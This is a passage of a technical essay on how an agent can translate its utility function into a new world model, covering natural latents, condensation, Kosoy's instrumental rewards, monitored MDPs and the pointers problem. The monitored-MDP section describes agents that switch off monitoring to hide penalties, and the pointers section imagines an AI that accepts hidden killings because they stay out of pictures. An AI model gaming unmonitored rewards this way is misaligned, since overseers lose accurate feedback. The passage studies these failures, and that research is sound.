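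The golden mean process, in which a 0 is always followed by a 1, fails this test. Its causal state is the last symbol, and its reverse-time causal state is the next symbol.

| | Next symbol 0 | Next symbol 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Last symbol 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Last symbol 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Either causal state can be followed by a 1, so the whole table is one block. Since the last and next symbols are not independent within that block, the process has no exact natural latent. The entropies are consistent with this, because the causal state carries 0.918 bits while the past and future share only 0.252 bits.

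The approximate conditions don't help much here, because a small error doesn't show that a latent is worth translating to. As a latent, the causal state has no mediation error, but its redundancy error with respect to the future is 0.667 bits. A constant has no redundancy error and a mediation error of 0.252 bits, so it scores better even though it contains no information about the process.

A process that does have a natural latent is an infinite sequence of flips, with no first or last flip, of a coin chosen from two differently loaded ones. The past and future frequencies each reveal which coin was chosen, and given the coin, past and future are independent. The coin's identity is a permanently conserved bit that is both the causal state and an exact natural latent.

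A natural latent doesn't have to be permanent. In the even process, where 1s come in blocks of even length, the causal state is whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. The number of 1s before the next 0 must have the same parity, so the state can be inferred from the future as well as the past, which makes it a natural latent. The golden mean process has no natural latent, even though its causal states have the same transition probabilities. But if X₂ is the even process's future starting a hundred steps later, it carries almost no information about the current parity, whereas the coin's identity can still be inferred after a gap of any length.

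Causal states and natural latents are therefore not interchangeable as translation targets. Every process has causal states, but many processes have no natural latent between past and future to which an agent could anchor its utility function.

### Which observables, and how many

The gap of a hundred steps is a case of a more general objection, that the natural latent depends on how one divides the world into observables. In a photograph of a flag with three horizontal stripes, the left and right halves both show all three colours, so the colours are a natural latent between them. The top half doesn't show the colour of the bottom stripe, so the same colours are not a natural latent between the top and bottom halves.

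Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some division. They suggest that agents who want to communicate look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist and use words for those latents. They add that the agents would still have to work out which words go with which parts. This seems right, but it moves some of the ambiguity from the latents to the observables. An agent updating its own model is better off than two strangers, since its sensors stay the same and it can keep the old division.

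The number of observables also causes difficulty. If you treat 1,000 die rolls as 1,000 observables, the bias fails the redundancy condition, because one roll gives little information about it. Wentworth and Lorell instead use a weaker condition, that any 999 of the rolls give about the same estimate, and admit that their error bound then becomes quite poor because it grows with the number of observables. They address this by grouping the rolls into two halves, which works well for a die because any two halves will do, but with the flag the choice of halves matters.

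They acknowledge that exact natural latents are rare, but point out that the theorems tolerate error. However, the error terms cover only mediation and redundancy. Alice and Bob must still agree exactly on the probabilities of X₁ and X₂, and an agent that has just learned better physics will usually have changed its predictions at least slightly.

### Latents that the observables do not quite determine

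The redundancy condition above makes the latent a function of each observable. Wentworth and Lorell started with a weaker condition. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Alice's latent was only a stochastic function of Bob's, so each of Bob's states gave a probability distribution over hers. They call latents that meet the weaker condition stochastic natural latents, and those that meet the stronger one deterministic natural latents. For a stochastic natural latent, each of the three variables X₁, X₂ and Λ must mediate between the other two.

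A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) gave an example in which the temperature of a room affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you get goosebumps. Once you have checked one, the other tells you nothing more about the temperature. You still don't know the exact temperature, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one. Wentworth replied that the deterministic version would probably be whether the temperature is one at which the mirror fogs.

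In the exact case, a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does, because the block label is itself a deterministic natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell wanted the same result for approximate latents. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, because you can search for three variables that each mediate between the other two, but only deterministic ones give Alice a function. Wentworth and Lorell published a proof in August 2025, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal flaw in it.

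A year later Lorell (2026), in *Redux*, produced a valid proof after about a month of work with language models, in a form that the proof checker Lean has verified. For any two observables with finitely many values, it gives a deterministic latent that satisfies

total deterministic error ≤ C × total stochastic error,

where the errors on the right can be those of any stochastic latent and C is a universal constant. The first proof had C = 1771. Later contributions reduced it to 698 and then 96, and another proof shows that C cannot be less than about 1.948. There is also a version for any number of observables, with a bound that depends on how many there are.

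This settles that if an approximate natural latent of either kind exists, so does one of the other kind, but the guarantee on its error is weak in practice. With C = 96, a stochastic latent whose errors total 0.01 bits guarantees only a deterministic one whose errors total less than about one bit. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026) points out that a constant, a copy of X₁ and a copy of X₂ are always available as latents. The constant's total error is I(X₁;X₂), so when this is less than about one bit, the constant already meets the guarantee. Lorell expects the true value of C to be around 2.

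Replacing a stochastic latent with a deterministic one that mediates at least as well can increase the redundancy error by an arbitrarily large factor. Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, showed this in a comment on Lorell's post. Let X₁ be a fair coin flip and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong with probability q. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ with a small probability λ and is otherwise blank. It mediates slightly better than a constant does, and its redundancy error is λ times h(q), the uncertainty of an event with probability q. Any deterministic latent that mediates better than a constant has a redundancy error of at least h(q), which is 1/λ times as large, and λ can be as small as you like.

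### Condensation

A single latent shared by all the observables is often too crude. In a photograph of a street, all the patches share the lighting, some share the colour of a bus, and fewer share the lettering on its side. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with latents at several levels at once. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, says that the theory's goals and methods resemble those of Wentworth's work on natural latents.

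Condensation starts from a list of observables and tags each latent with the ones it helps to determine. The latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it exactly. The score of any group of observables is the sum of the entropies of all the latents that contribute to at least one of them, with each latent's entropy conditional on the latents with wider tags. This score can't be lower than the group's joint entropy, which is close to the shortest possible average description length, as Harwood (2026) explains in *Condensation*. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every group, so describing a few observables never requires storing anything irrelevant to them.

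*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (2026) works through an example with 36 points in a plane. The points form four clusters, and nearby clusters form two groups. A model that generates all the points from one long vector scores well only on the full set, because describing even one point takes the whole vector. Separate latents for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape that all the clusters share score much better on most sets of points. Their scores are still imperfect because one point gives only a rough idea of its cluster's centre.

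A condensation is perfect when any single observable determines every latent that contributes to it and the latents satisfy certain independence conditions, which order them from wider tags to narrower ones. These two requirements are redundancy and mediation applied at every level. For two observables, a perfect condensation exists exactly when an exact natural latent does, so the golden mean process has no perfect condensation. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* also gives approximate versions of this correspondence. A natural latent with error ε yields a condensation with error 2ε, and a condensation yields a natural latent of the weaker, all-but-one kind for any subset of the observables. If the subset has almost no further structure inside it, the natural latent is the stronger kind.

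This partly answers the objection about dividing up the world, since nobody has to decide in advance which observables to compare, but someone still has to supply the list. *Research directions in condensation* describes an almost perfect case, with a collection of biased dice and observables that each contain information about some of them, but calls for better-developed examples.

The uniqueness result is also weaker than the one for a single natural latent. If two agents have perfect condensations of the same observables, their individual latents need not match, but each latent taken together with all the latents above it (those whose tags include its own) does match. One agent might store the position of a cluster's centre, while another stores its distance and direction from the centre of the group. Neither can work out the other's latent without the group's centre, so a utility function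 that depends on where the cluster is may need both the relative position and the group's centre in the new model, even if it needed only one latent in the old.

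## Carrying the utility function over and testing whether it survives

An agent that has reduced its world model to predictive states still has a utility function U that takes the original states as inputs. Let q be the map that sends each original state to its class. To carry U over, the agent needs a function V on the classes such that V(q(s)) = U(s) for every state s. It can have one if and only if U gives equal value to all the states in each class. This is the factoring test, and the proof takes two lines:

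- If V exists and q(s) = q(s′), then U(s) = V(q(s)) = V(q(s′)) = U(s′).
- If U is constant on every class, let V of a class be the value that U gives to any of its members.

V is also unique, because every class has at least one member. If a second agent's reduced model is isomorphic to the first agent's, the second agent can value each of its own states by finding the state's class, matching that class to one in the first agent's model, and looking up V there. When the classes contain histories instead of hidden states, the test applies to the expected utility given each history.

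### Agreeing on predictions and ignoring idle distinctions

To translate a utility function U through predictive states, the two models must agree on their predictions, and U must not depend on any predictively idle distinction, which is a difference between states that changes no probability in the set of predictions under consideration. The second requirement, the factoring test, is easy to confuse with the first, but it compares one model with what its owner wants rather than with the other model.

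In de Blanc's corridor, a utility function that rewards only the right end passes the factoring test, because the right end is the only cell in its class, but the four-cell and five-cell models do not agree. For the agent that wants the invisible lamp lit, the models agree but the utility function fails the test. More evidence can bring two models into agreement, but it can't make that utility function pass.

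A real change of theory usually changes some predictions, since better predictions are the main reason to adopt a new theory. Wentworth and Lorell set a weaker condition, agreement on two chosen observables, which can survive such a change. It can also hold between agents that learned from different sources, as noted in the discussion under *Why Care About Natural Latents?* For example, new physics might change an agent's predictions about single atoms but not about the thermometers in two rooms of the same house. The agent could then still carry over a value that depends only on the temperature the two rooms share.

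This makes the factoring test harder to pass. U must now be a function of the natural latent, so it cannot depend on anything the agent cannot determine from each observable separately. That includes many differences that affect predictions, such as a draught that cools only one of the rooms.

The agreement on the chosen observables also has to be very close. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, describe two strings of a million bits each. One agent is almost certain that the second string is a copy of the first, and the other is almost certain that the strings are random and unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰. The string is a natural latent for the first agent, and a constant is one for the second. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, yet they differ by a million bits. Only about 50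 bits of evidence separate the two agents. If the first agent had defined its utility function in terms of the string, an update of that size could leave the utility function with no latent to refer to.

Wentworth and Lorell partly repair this by constructing the latent from resampled copies of the observables. They can then bound how far the two agents' latents diverge in what they imply about the observables. The bound grows with the number of observables, and they call it mediocre. A reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses separate, each with its own latents, and assign probabilities to them. This seems a better description of an agent in an ontological crisis, which for a while has both its old and new theories.

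### A hidden bit

Suppose the models agree completely and the only problem is an idle distinction, a hidden bit h in the agent's world that never affects an observation. The agent gets utility 10 when h = 1 and 0 when h = 0. The bit starts at 1 with probability 0.8, and one of the agent's actions flips it.

After a history without a flip, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. After one flip, h is 1 only if it started at 0, so the expected value is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The two histories give the same predictions under every course of action, so they share one predictive state.

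No single number on that state can be both 8 and 2, so whatever number the agent assigns, flipping and not flipping come out equally good. If someone offers it a reward worth 1 for a single flip, it accepts under the reduced utility function. Under its original one it would have refused, because flipping is worth only 2 + 1 = 3 and not flipping is worth 8, so accepting leaves it 5 worse off by its original standard.

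A utility function on whole histories preserves the difference by giving 8 to histories with an even number of flips and 2 to those with an odd number. But these utilities depend on the 0.8 probability that h starts at 1, which no observation could support or correct. A rival model that sets this probability to 0.2 predicts the same observations but reverses the agent's preference. To keep its values, the agent has to keep its old beliefs about h as well as its history.

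Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, study this failure in partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), the standard model of an agent whose observations depend on a hidden state. They prove that in some POMDPs, of which the hidden bit is a small example, no function of the predictive state, linear or otherwise, gives the expected reward.

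They also give an exact condition for a linear formula to work. What they call an outcome vector lists the probability of a given sequence of observations from each hidden state if the agent takes a given sequence of actions. A linear formula recovers the rewards if and only if, for each action, the list of rewards by hidden state is a weighted sum of outcome vectors. For the hidden bit, every outcome vector has two equal entries, because h makes no difference to what the agent sees. Any weighted sum of them is therefore a multiple of (1, 1). The list of rewards is (0, 10), so no linear formula recovers it.

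This condition can be stricter than the factoring test applied state by state. The machine described earlier announces a pair of digits, repeats whichever one the agent asks for and then draws a new pair. A utility function that assigns 1 to the pair 11 and 0 to the other pairs passes the state-by-state test, because each pair is its own predictive state. But an agent that missed the announcement might think that 11 and 00 are equally likely, or that 10 and 01 are. Under either belief, it expects a 1 half the time whichever digit it asks for. Its expected utility is 1/2 under the first belief and 0 under the second, so the utility function passes on the states but fails on the beliefs. If there are as many independent outcome vectors as hidden states, as in the four-cell corridor, this can't happen and any values on the states survive.

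When the condition fails, one can still look for the closest linear formula. Baisero and Amato try this on an agent that collects a load at one end of a five-cell corridor and drops it at the other, with a reward for each. The agent can see whether it is at one end, the other or in between, but not whether it is carrying a load. The model has ten hidden states but only five independent outcome vectors, which all depend only on position. The closest formula therefore averages the rewards for a loaded and an unloaded agent in each cell. An agent that follows this formula can repeatedly collect half the loading reward near one end of the corridor without ever delivering a load.

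Applied to the hidden bit, the same method assigns 5 to both values of h, because it weights the hidden states equally and ignores the 0.8. Baisero and Amato find that a non-trivial share of the problems in a public collection of POMDPs fail their condition, and that any approximation error is likely to change the best behaviour drastically. They address this by making the representation predict rewards as well as observations.

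### Kosoy's imperceptible rewards

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, avoids translating between models by defining rewards on a space that already contains the states of every model. The motivation is that people and agents often want things they don't perceive. In one of her examples, Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa and will probably never see the result.

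She first shows what goes wrong if one simply puts rewards on the hidden states of a POMDP. In her example, the environment has a starting state worth 1/2, a good state worth 1 and a bad state worth 0. The agent has two actions and always gets the same observation. Under one hypothesis, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad state. Under the other, it is the reverse. The agent knows the rewards of all three states and can't do anything irreversible, but it can never learn which action to take.

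A natural response is to replace the true reward with its expected value given the history, which Kosoy calls the perceived effective reward. For the hidden bit, its values are 8 and 2. Every policy keeps the same expected utility, so an agent that only wants to maximise expected utility under its own beliefs loses nothing.

However, the replacement does not preserve Bayesian regret, which is the gap between what the agent expects to earn and what it could have expected to earn if it had known the true environment from the start. Suppose that both hypotheses in the unlearnable example are equally likely and that a reward n steps away counts for γⁿ. The perceived effective reward is always 1/2, so even an agent that knows the environment earns

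½ × 1/(1−γ).

With the true reward, the informed agent earns 1/2 at the start and 1 at every later step:

½ + γ/(1−γ).

For γ = 0.9, these come to 5 and 9.5. An agent that doesn't know which hypothesis is true expects 5 whatever it does, so its regret is 4.5 under the true reward and zero under the averaged one. Averaging hides the loss from ignorance because it calculates the informed agent's rewards as if that agent didn't know how the environment behaves. With the hidden bit, an informed agent would flip h only when h started at 0 and would always get 10. An uninformed agent that never flips h has a true regret of 2, but its regret under the averaged values is again zero.

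### Rewards that an experiment can estimate

Kosoy solves this by attaching rewards to instrumental states, which describe only how the environment responds to the agent. She defines them recursively, starting with a single state for zero steps. For each action, an instrumental state for n + 1 steps gives the probability of each observation and, for each observation that can occur, an instrumental state for the remaining n steps. Continuing the recursion indefinitely gives a complete description of how the environment would respond to every course of action. Two instrumental states that give the same probabilities under every policy are the same state.

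Every predictive state of every model corresponds to a point in this space. A POMDP with known transition probabilities has exactly one map from its hidden states to instrumental states. A reward defined on the whole space therefore gives a reward in any model, so the model's predictions don't have to agree with the agent's old ones. Defining such a reward requires specifying in advance how valuable every possible environment is.

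Kosoy requires the reward R to be continuous and affine. Continuity means that for any margin of error there is some number of steps such that two states that agree that far have rewards within the margin. Affine means that

R(pμ + (1−p)ν) = p R(μ) + (1−p) R(ν)

for any instrumental states μ and ν and any probability p. The reason is that no experiment can distinguish the mixed state on the left from a lottery that starts the agent in μ with probability p and in ν otherwise. If R valued them differently, it would again depend on something unobservable.

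In the digit machine, an even mixture of 11 and 00 is the same instrumental state as an even mixture of 10 and 01, so an affine reward must satisfy R(11) + R(00) = R(10) + R(01). The sum of the two digits satisfies this equation, since 2 + 0 = 1 + 1. The equation rules out a reward of 1 for the pair 11 and 0 for every other pair, since 1 + 0 ≠ 0 + 0.

Kosoy then proves that these rewards are exactly the ones an experiment can estimate. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, together with a bounded score for each history it might produce. Its expected score is always a continuous affine function of the state in which it began. Conversely, every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 equals the expected score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2. To estimate the sum of the two digits, the agent flips a coin to choose one, asks for it and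 doubles the answer. No experiment can estimate whether both digits are 1, because the machine replaces the pair after a single question.

An experiment may also ruin what it measures. Kosoy imagines Clippy, an agent that wants paperclips and has levers that operate machinery inside a closed box. Clippy can open a shutter to look in, but opening it makes the machinery thrash and destroys the paperclips. Clippy has to look now and then while it learns. Afterwards, it mostly has to keep the shutter closed and make paperclips it can't see.

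Kosoy also allows rewards that depend on both the instrumental state and the remembered history, which she calls semi-instrumental. The agent can still estimate such a reward by experiment, but may no longer be able to if it forgets its past. These rewards can represent the value of the pair 11, if the agent remembers the announcement, and also the hidden bit's values of 8 and 2, which depend only on the number of flips. But the class is so broad that, for any policy and any prior beliefs, it contains a reward that makes the policy optimal, such as one that rewards each history in which the agent did what the policy prescribes. The fact that a utility function can be written on histories is therefore little evidence that the agent is pursuing anything in the world.

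With some further assumptions, an agent can learn to do well by these rewards. Kosoy proves this for agents that see the state but don't know what it means, such as a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. Her algorithm alternates between acting on a hypothesis drawn from its current beliefs and running the experiment that estimates the reward. Its regret per step goes to zero as γ approaches 1, roughly with the cube root of 1−γ. The bound gets worse as the experiment takes longer, and it does not apply if the agent can make a mistake that it can never recover from. (Kosoy also assumes that the observations never end, which makes the agent's own death hard to deal with.)

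### From one model to all of them

An agent in an ontological crisis normally has a reward for the states of one old model, not for every possible environment. Those states fix the reward at some points of Kosoy's space. Because the reward is affine, they also fix it at every weighted combination of those points whose weights add up to 1. Elsewhere the reward could be almost anything. If the old states are linearly related, as the four digit pairs are, the old reward may have no affine extension.

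De Blanc's corridor shows how much freedom this leaves. Here are two experiments that both give 1 for the right end of the four-cell corridor and 0 for every other cell:

- Move left and then right, and score 1 if the sensor now shows the right end.
- Move left three times, and score 1 if the sensor shows the left end for the first time after the third move.

In the five-cell corridor, the two-move experiment gives 1 for the new right end, and the three-move experiment gives 1 for the cell next to it. These are the two answers de Blanc considered, and nothing in the old model favours either.

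Kosoy considers several ways to choose an extension. One takes the extension that varies least, but the natural measures of variation usually leave ties. Another takes the reward whose experiment and scoring rule have the shortest computer program, and a third averages over extensions, giving simpler ones more weight. The last two would probably favour the two-move experiment here, though the answer could depend on the programming language. She also doubts that de Blanc's fitted maps produce affine rewards in general, and leaves the choice of extension to future research.

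### When the agent cannot always see its reward

Later work has mostly kept the reward separate instead of building it out of predictions. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a monitor to the usual reinforcement learning setting. The agent sees the state of the environment, but the monitor determines whether it also sees the reward. The reward counts towards the agent's total either way. For example, a household robot that spills water while the owner is out has still done something bad, even if the floor dries before anyone notices.

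The agent must not treat an unseen reward as zero. In one example from Parisi and colleagues, a move has a reward of −10 and the return move has a reward of 2. An agent that turns off monitoring for the first move and counts its missing reward as zero calculates a gain of 2 per round trip, when the true result is a loss of 8. In tests on small grids, agents of this kind walked through penalty cells while unmonitored. Agents that updated only when they saw a reward could find their way only when monitored. Learning a reward model from the monitored steps and using it to fill in the missing rewards gave the best policy in all three grids. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method works if the agent can keep returning to every state, can see every reward under some circumstances, and never receives a false one.

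Such an agent may end up pursuing a reward that it never sees again. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one at the far end, where the agent can see what the coins are worth only by pressing a button that carries a penalty. The best policy is to fetch the large coin without pressing the button. An agent that explores by assuming the best about whatever it hasn't seen never learns this. It values both coins highly, takes the nearer one and sees no reward that could correct its estimate. The paper's method avoids this by sending the agent to whichever state and action it has tried least.

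If a reward is always hidden, the agent can never distinguish between problems that differ only in that reward. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst. In their example, one path leads to gold and the other to either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest, but the agent never sees the result of the second path. It learns to take the gold. The paper gives the first bound on how much experience an agent needs to reach this cautious policy. A worst-case rule helps less with the hidden bit, because h could be 0 whether or not the agent flips it. If those are the only two choices, the rule scores both at zero and doesn't use the 0.8, just like the single predictive state.

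*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) defines a problem as solvable if some policy is optimal for all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart. This is more useful here than the definition from Kazemipour and colleagues, who call a problem unsolvable if even one reward is never observable. Under the first definition, a hidden reward doesn't make a problem unsolvable if it is the same whatever the agent does. The lamp behind the corridor wall is an example. An agent that wants the lamp lit fails the factoring test, but merging lit and dark changes none of the agent's choices as long as the agent can't affect the lamp and the lamp's value is added to the value of everything else. The hidden bit is worse because the agent can flip it.

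### The pointers problem

The utility functions in these examples are simple and known exactly, but human values are neither, and they also depend on latents. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks which variables in the environment, or in another agent's world model, correspond to the latents in a person's own model. People want others to be happy, not just look happy, and a smile may be indistinguishable from a rictus grin in a photograph. They care about strangers they will never meet or think about. Someone may hope a person who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, and never find out.

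An AI that is meant to help someone may make wrong predictions if it uses that person's world model, but its own model may not contain the latents the person cares about. Optimising the person's estimate of how good things are doesn't solve this problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that learns someone's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds. It might conclude that mass killings are acceptable as long as they stay out of the news, because the person gives a world a lower rating only when its pictures happen to show graves.

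Wentworth says that some latents correspond to something outside the model. An alien with a very different world model could still notice that examining one tree gives it information about other trees. In terms of natural latents, we can ask whether each thing a person values mediates between two parts of the world and can be read off either part. The general characteristics of trees come close to meeting both conditions, with two different woods as the observables. Happiness is harder because a face alone may not reveal it. We would have to find two other observables that each reveal it and have little else in common, perhaps how someone talks to a friend and how they spend a free afternoon.

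The missing person is an easier case than it seems, because the observables need not be ones that the person who cares will ever see, as long as both models assign them the same probabilities. The missing person's letters and the neighbours' recollections might serve as such observables. The hidden bit has none, because no observation by anyone depends on it.

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* suggests that most everyday concepts, such as cars, trees and orange-ness, are probably more complicated than a single natural latent. Each would be a structure built from several latents, each natural under different conditions. If so, the translation guarantee for a single latent does not yet apply to most of what people value, and someone would have to prove a similar guarantee for these structures.

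Even a natural latent might not translate into something the person would accept. Wentworth gives the happiness of ghosts as an example of a latent that corresponds to nothing real. Suppose someone believes that a restless ghost causes the knocking in their house, that the ghost's mood can be inferred from either the upstairs or the downstairs noises, and that these noises are independent given its mood. The ghost's mood is then a natural latent. In a plumber's model, the state of the old pipes mediates between the same noises, so by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem it determines the ghost's mood. The person's wish for a contented ghost therefore translates unambiguously into a wish for quiet pipes.

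## Choosing what the statistic has to predict

When a utility function fails the factoring test, the predictive states have merged some states that it values differently. The first repair to try is to make the states predict more. A sufficient statistic is always sufficient for something, and James and colleagues define the minimal one as a statistic "of X about Y", which groups the values of X that give the same distribution for Y. Until someone names Y, "minimal" has no meaning. The minimal sufficient statistic of X about an unrelated variable is a constant, and that of X about X itself is X. (Natural latents have a similar dependence on how one splits the world into observables.)

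Enriching the target can split classes but never merge them. Suppose that Y is a function g of a richer target Y′, and that x and x′ give the same probabilities for Y′. The probability of a value y is the sum of the probabilities of all the values of Y′ that g sends to y. This sum is the same for x and x′, so they also give the same probabilities for Y. The partition for Y′ is therefore the same as the partition for Y or finer.

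### Colours and suits

The robot with the deck of cards sees only whether the top card is red or black, and it can either move that card to the bottom or shuffle. Shrink the deck to four cards, one of each suit, which have 24 possible arrangements. How many of these the robot can merge depends on the target:

| What the states have to predict | Classes | Arrangements in each class |
|---|---|---|
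| The colour of the next card | 2 | 12 |
| The colours of all future cards | 6 | 4 |
| The suits of all future cards | 24 | 1 |

Suppose the robot wants a heart on top. With all future colours as the target, each class with a red card on top contains two arrangements with the heart there and two with the diamond, so the utility function fails the factoring test. The robot can give a red card the average value of 1/2, but then it no longer prefers hearts to diamonds. If it gets a sensor that reads suits, every arrangement has its own class and the robot can prefer hearts again.

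A robot that sees suits can also act on the preference, by moving cards to the bottom until the heart comes up and then shuffling. This takes 2.5 cards on average, so the heart is on top 40% of the time. For a robot that sees only colours, the best policy is to shuffle if the first card is red and otherwise to continue until both red cards have come up, which puts the heart on top about 32% of the time. The average of 1/2 doesn't cause this difference, because nothing the colour-only robot does can make a red card more likely to be the heart. In the earlier example of the hidden bit, averaging did make the agent do worse, because the agent could change the thing it valued.

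The target also includes how far ahead the robot has to predict. In the 13-card deck, the counts of red and black cards that Rosas and colleagues propose to keep are enough to predict the next colour on the first pass through the deck, but even then they are not enough for longer predictions, because they leave out the order of the colours. Shalizi notes more generally in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* that a statistic can contain everything needed to predict one step ahead but not further.

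### What a sufficient statistic guarantees

A theorem by David Blackwell and Abraham Girshick seems to make the choice of target less pressing. As *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016) explains it, the best strategy under any loss function needs only a sufficient statistic, never the full data. A loss function L(y, a) gives the cost of taking action a when the target has the value y, so it is a utility function with the sign reversed. The expected loss of an action, given data x, is

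Σ p(y|x) L(y, a), summed over the values y.

If T is sufficient, p(y|x) depends on x only through T(x). The expected loss of each action is then the same for all data with the same value of T, and so is the best action.

But L takes only the target and the action as inputs, so "any loss function" means any loss function on the target. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias ten times, gets three heads, and offers you a prize for correctly guessing whether the first flip was heads. The number of heads is sufficient for the bias, but from it you can infer only that the first flip was heads with probability 3/10. With the full sequence, you would know the answer. The theorem doesn't apply because the prize depends on the first flip, not the bias.

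*Statistical reduction before the target is known* (2026) proves a converse for finite problems. If a statistic never raises the lowest achievable expected loss, for any finite set of actions and any loss function on a parameter θ, then it is sufficient for θ. Checking this with a single prior π that gives every θ a positive probability is enough, because a problem with prior ρ and loss L(θ, a) has the same expected losses as one with prior π and loss ρ(θ)L(θ, a)/π(θ).

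To protect every utility function that depends on θ, you therefore can't discard more than the minimal sufficient statistic does. If you know your own utility function, you can often discard more. For example, if you only want to bet at even odds on the eleventh flip, and you began with no reason to favour heads over tails, you only need to know which came up more often.

### Observations or physics

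Rosas and colleagues use the agent's observations as the target. They want a simulated world that the AI system under test can't distinguish from the real one, so only its observations matter to them. This target helps with utility translation because the sensor symbols stay the same when the agent changes its model. The resulting statistic keeps every difference that could ever affect the sensors and loses all others.

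At the other extreme, the target could be all physical variables. Physicists and engineers usually think of a state this way, as whatever determines a system's later behaviour, such as the angle and angular velocity of a pendulum. This target preserves every physical difference, including the suit of a card, which is a difference in the ink.

However, in classical mechanics one can calculate a system's present positions and velocities from its later ones. No two complete states lead to the same predictions, so the reduction merges nothing, and the agent has to find a value for every arrangement of the atoms. The list of physical variables also comes from a physical theory, so an agent that gives up classical physics for quantum physics loses the target.

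*Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* describes how the two targets are related. Suppose an observer takes coarse measurements of a system whose detailed physical state nobody sees. The predictive states of the measurements divide the detailed states into classes. Moving the system from one class to another changes the probabilities of later measurements. A change within a class "might still make a difference, but to something else". If someone values that other thing, the target has to include it.

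### Reward as the target

In reinforcement learning, the statistic usually has to predict the reward as well. The standard definition of bisimulation, which *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) sets out, requires merged states to give the same immediate reward for every action, whereas the epsilon-transducer requires them to give the same probabilities for each observation. Both definitions also require merged states to have the same probabilities of moving to each class. If an agent's reward depends on the lamp behind the corridor wall, "lit" and "dark" therefore remain separate states, even though the agent will never see the lamp.

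One can also preserve less than this. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise five kinds of merging that they had set out in 2006 for Markov decision processes (models whose states the agent can see). Each allows at least as much merging as the one above it:

| What the merging preserves | Is the best plan in the reduced model also best in the original? |
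|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

The last kind can fail because two states may share a best action but differ in value. An agent that has merged them can't tell which one to head for.

Their example is a grid world whose state includes the agent's position, a colour setting and a counter. Increasing the counter always reduces the reward by 1, while increasing the colour setting reduces it by more the higher the setting already is. The best policy does neither. To preserve the value of every action under that policy, the agent has to keep the colour setting, which affects the penalty for increasing it, but can drop the counter. If only the best action and its value have to be preserved, the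 agent can drop the colour setting too. The reduced model is enough for that reward, but it can't represent a later preference for a low counter because it no longer includes the counter.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extends part of the hierarchy to agents that can't see the full state. If a summary of the history can be updated step by step and predicts the next observation and the reward, it also predicts the next summary and the reward. Any summary that predicts the next summary and the reward preserves the value of every action under the best policy, but neither implication holds in reverse.

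The second condition has to include the reward, because a constant statistic predicts its own next value perfectly. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which a coarse abstraction merges two states with different best actions and still scores higher than the correct abstraction, whatever policy the agent follows. Data the agent collects by acting on the coarse abstraction can't reveal the mistake. To avoid this problem, the paper scores every abstraction against the same target, the value of the agent's actions.

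Ni and colleagues also list a 2019 method for learning causal states, which they classify as predicting rewards as well as observations. So at least one practical use of causal states in reinforcement learning has already added rewards to what the state must predict.

Value equivalence applies a similar idea to whole models. The Bellman update of a function v replaces its value at each state with the expected immediate reward plus a discount factor γ times the expected value of v at the next state. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and functions, if they give the same updates. A value-equivalent model can be wrong about which state comes next as long as the averages are correct. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents this as a way to learn models that leave out whatever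 is unrelated to the task. Adding a policy or function to the set can only reduce the number of models that qualify.

Other recent work uses even narrower targets. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) requires only features that predict whether the agent will complete a formally specified task, and notes that these may have far fewer dimensions than a representation that predicts every observation. In *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), a summary is sufficient if one particular agent performs as well with it as with the original, so it might not be sufficient for a better agent.

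### How much a narrow target saves

A narrow target doesn't always allow a small state, because predicting one feature may require keeping track of others. Talvitie, Wolfe and Singh (2007), in *Building Incomplete but Accurate Models*, give the example of an agent that moves around a 3×3 grid and only wants to predict whether it will be in the right-hand column. It can't merge the left and middle columns, since a step to the right reaches the right-hand column only from the middle. It can ignore rows, though, so it needs three classes instead of nine.

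If the agent also wanted to predict whether it would be in the top left corner, it would need to distinguish all nine squares, because each requires a different combination of upward and leftward moves to reach that corner. If a utility function depends on one more detail, adding that detail to the target can therefore undo most of the saving.

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced, saves memory by predicting the target imperfectly. It looks for the summary η(X) that maximises

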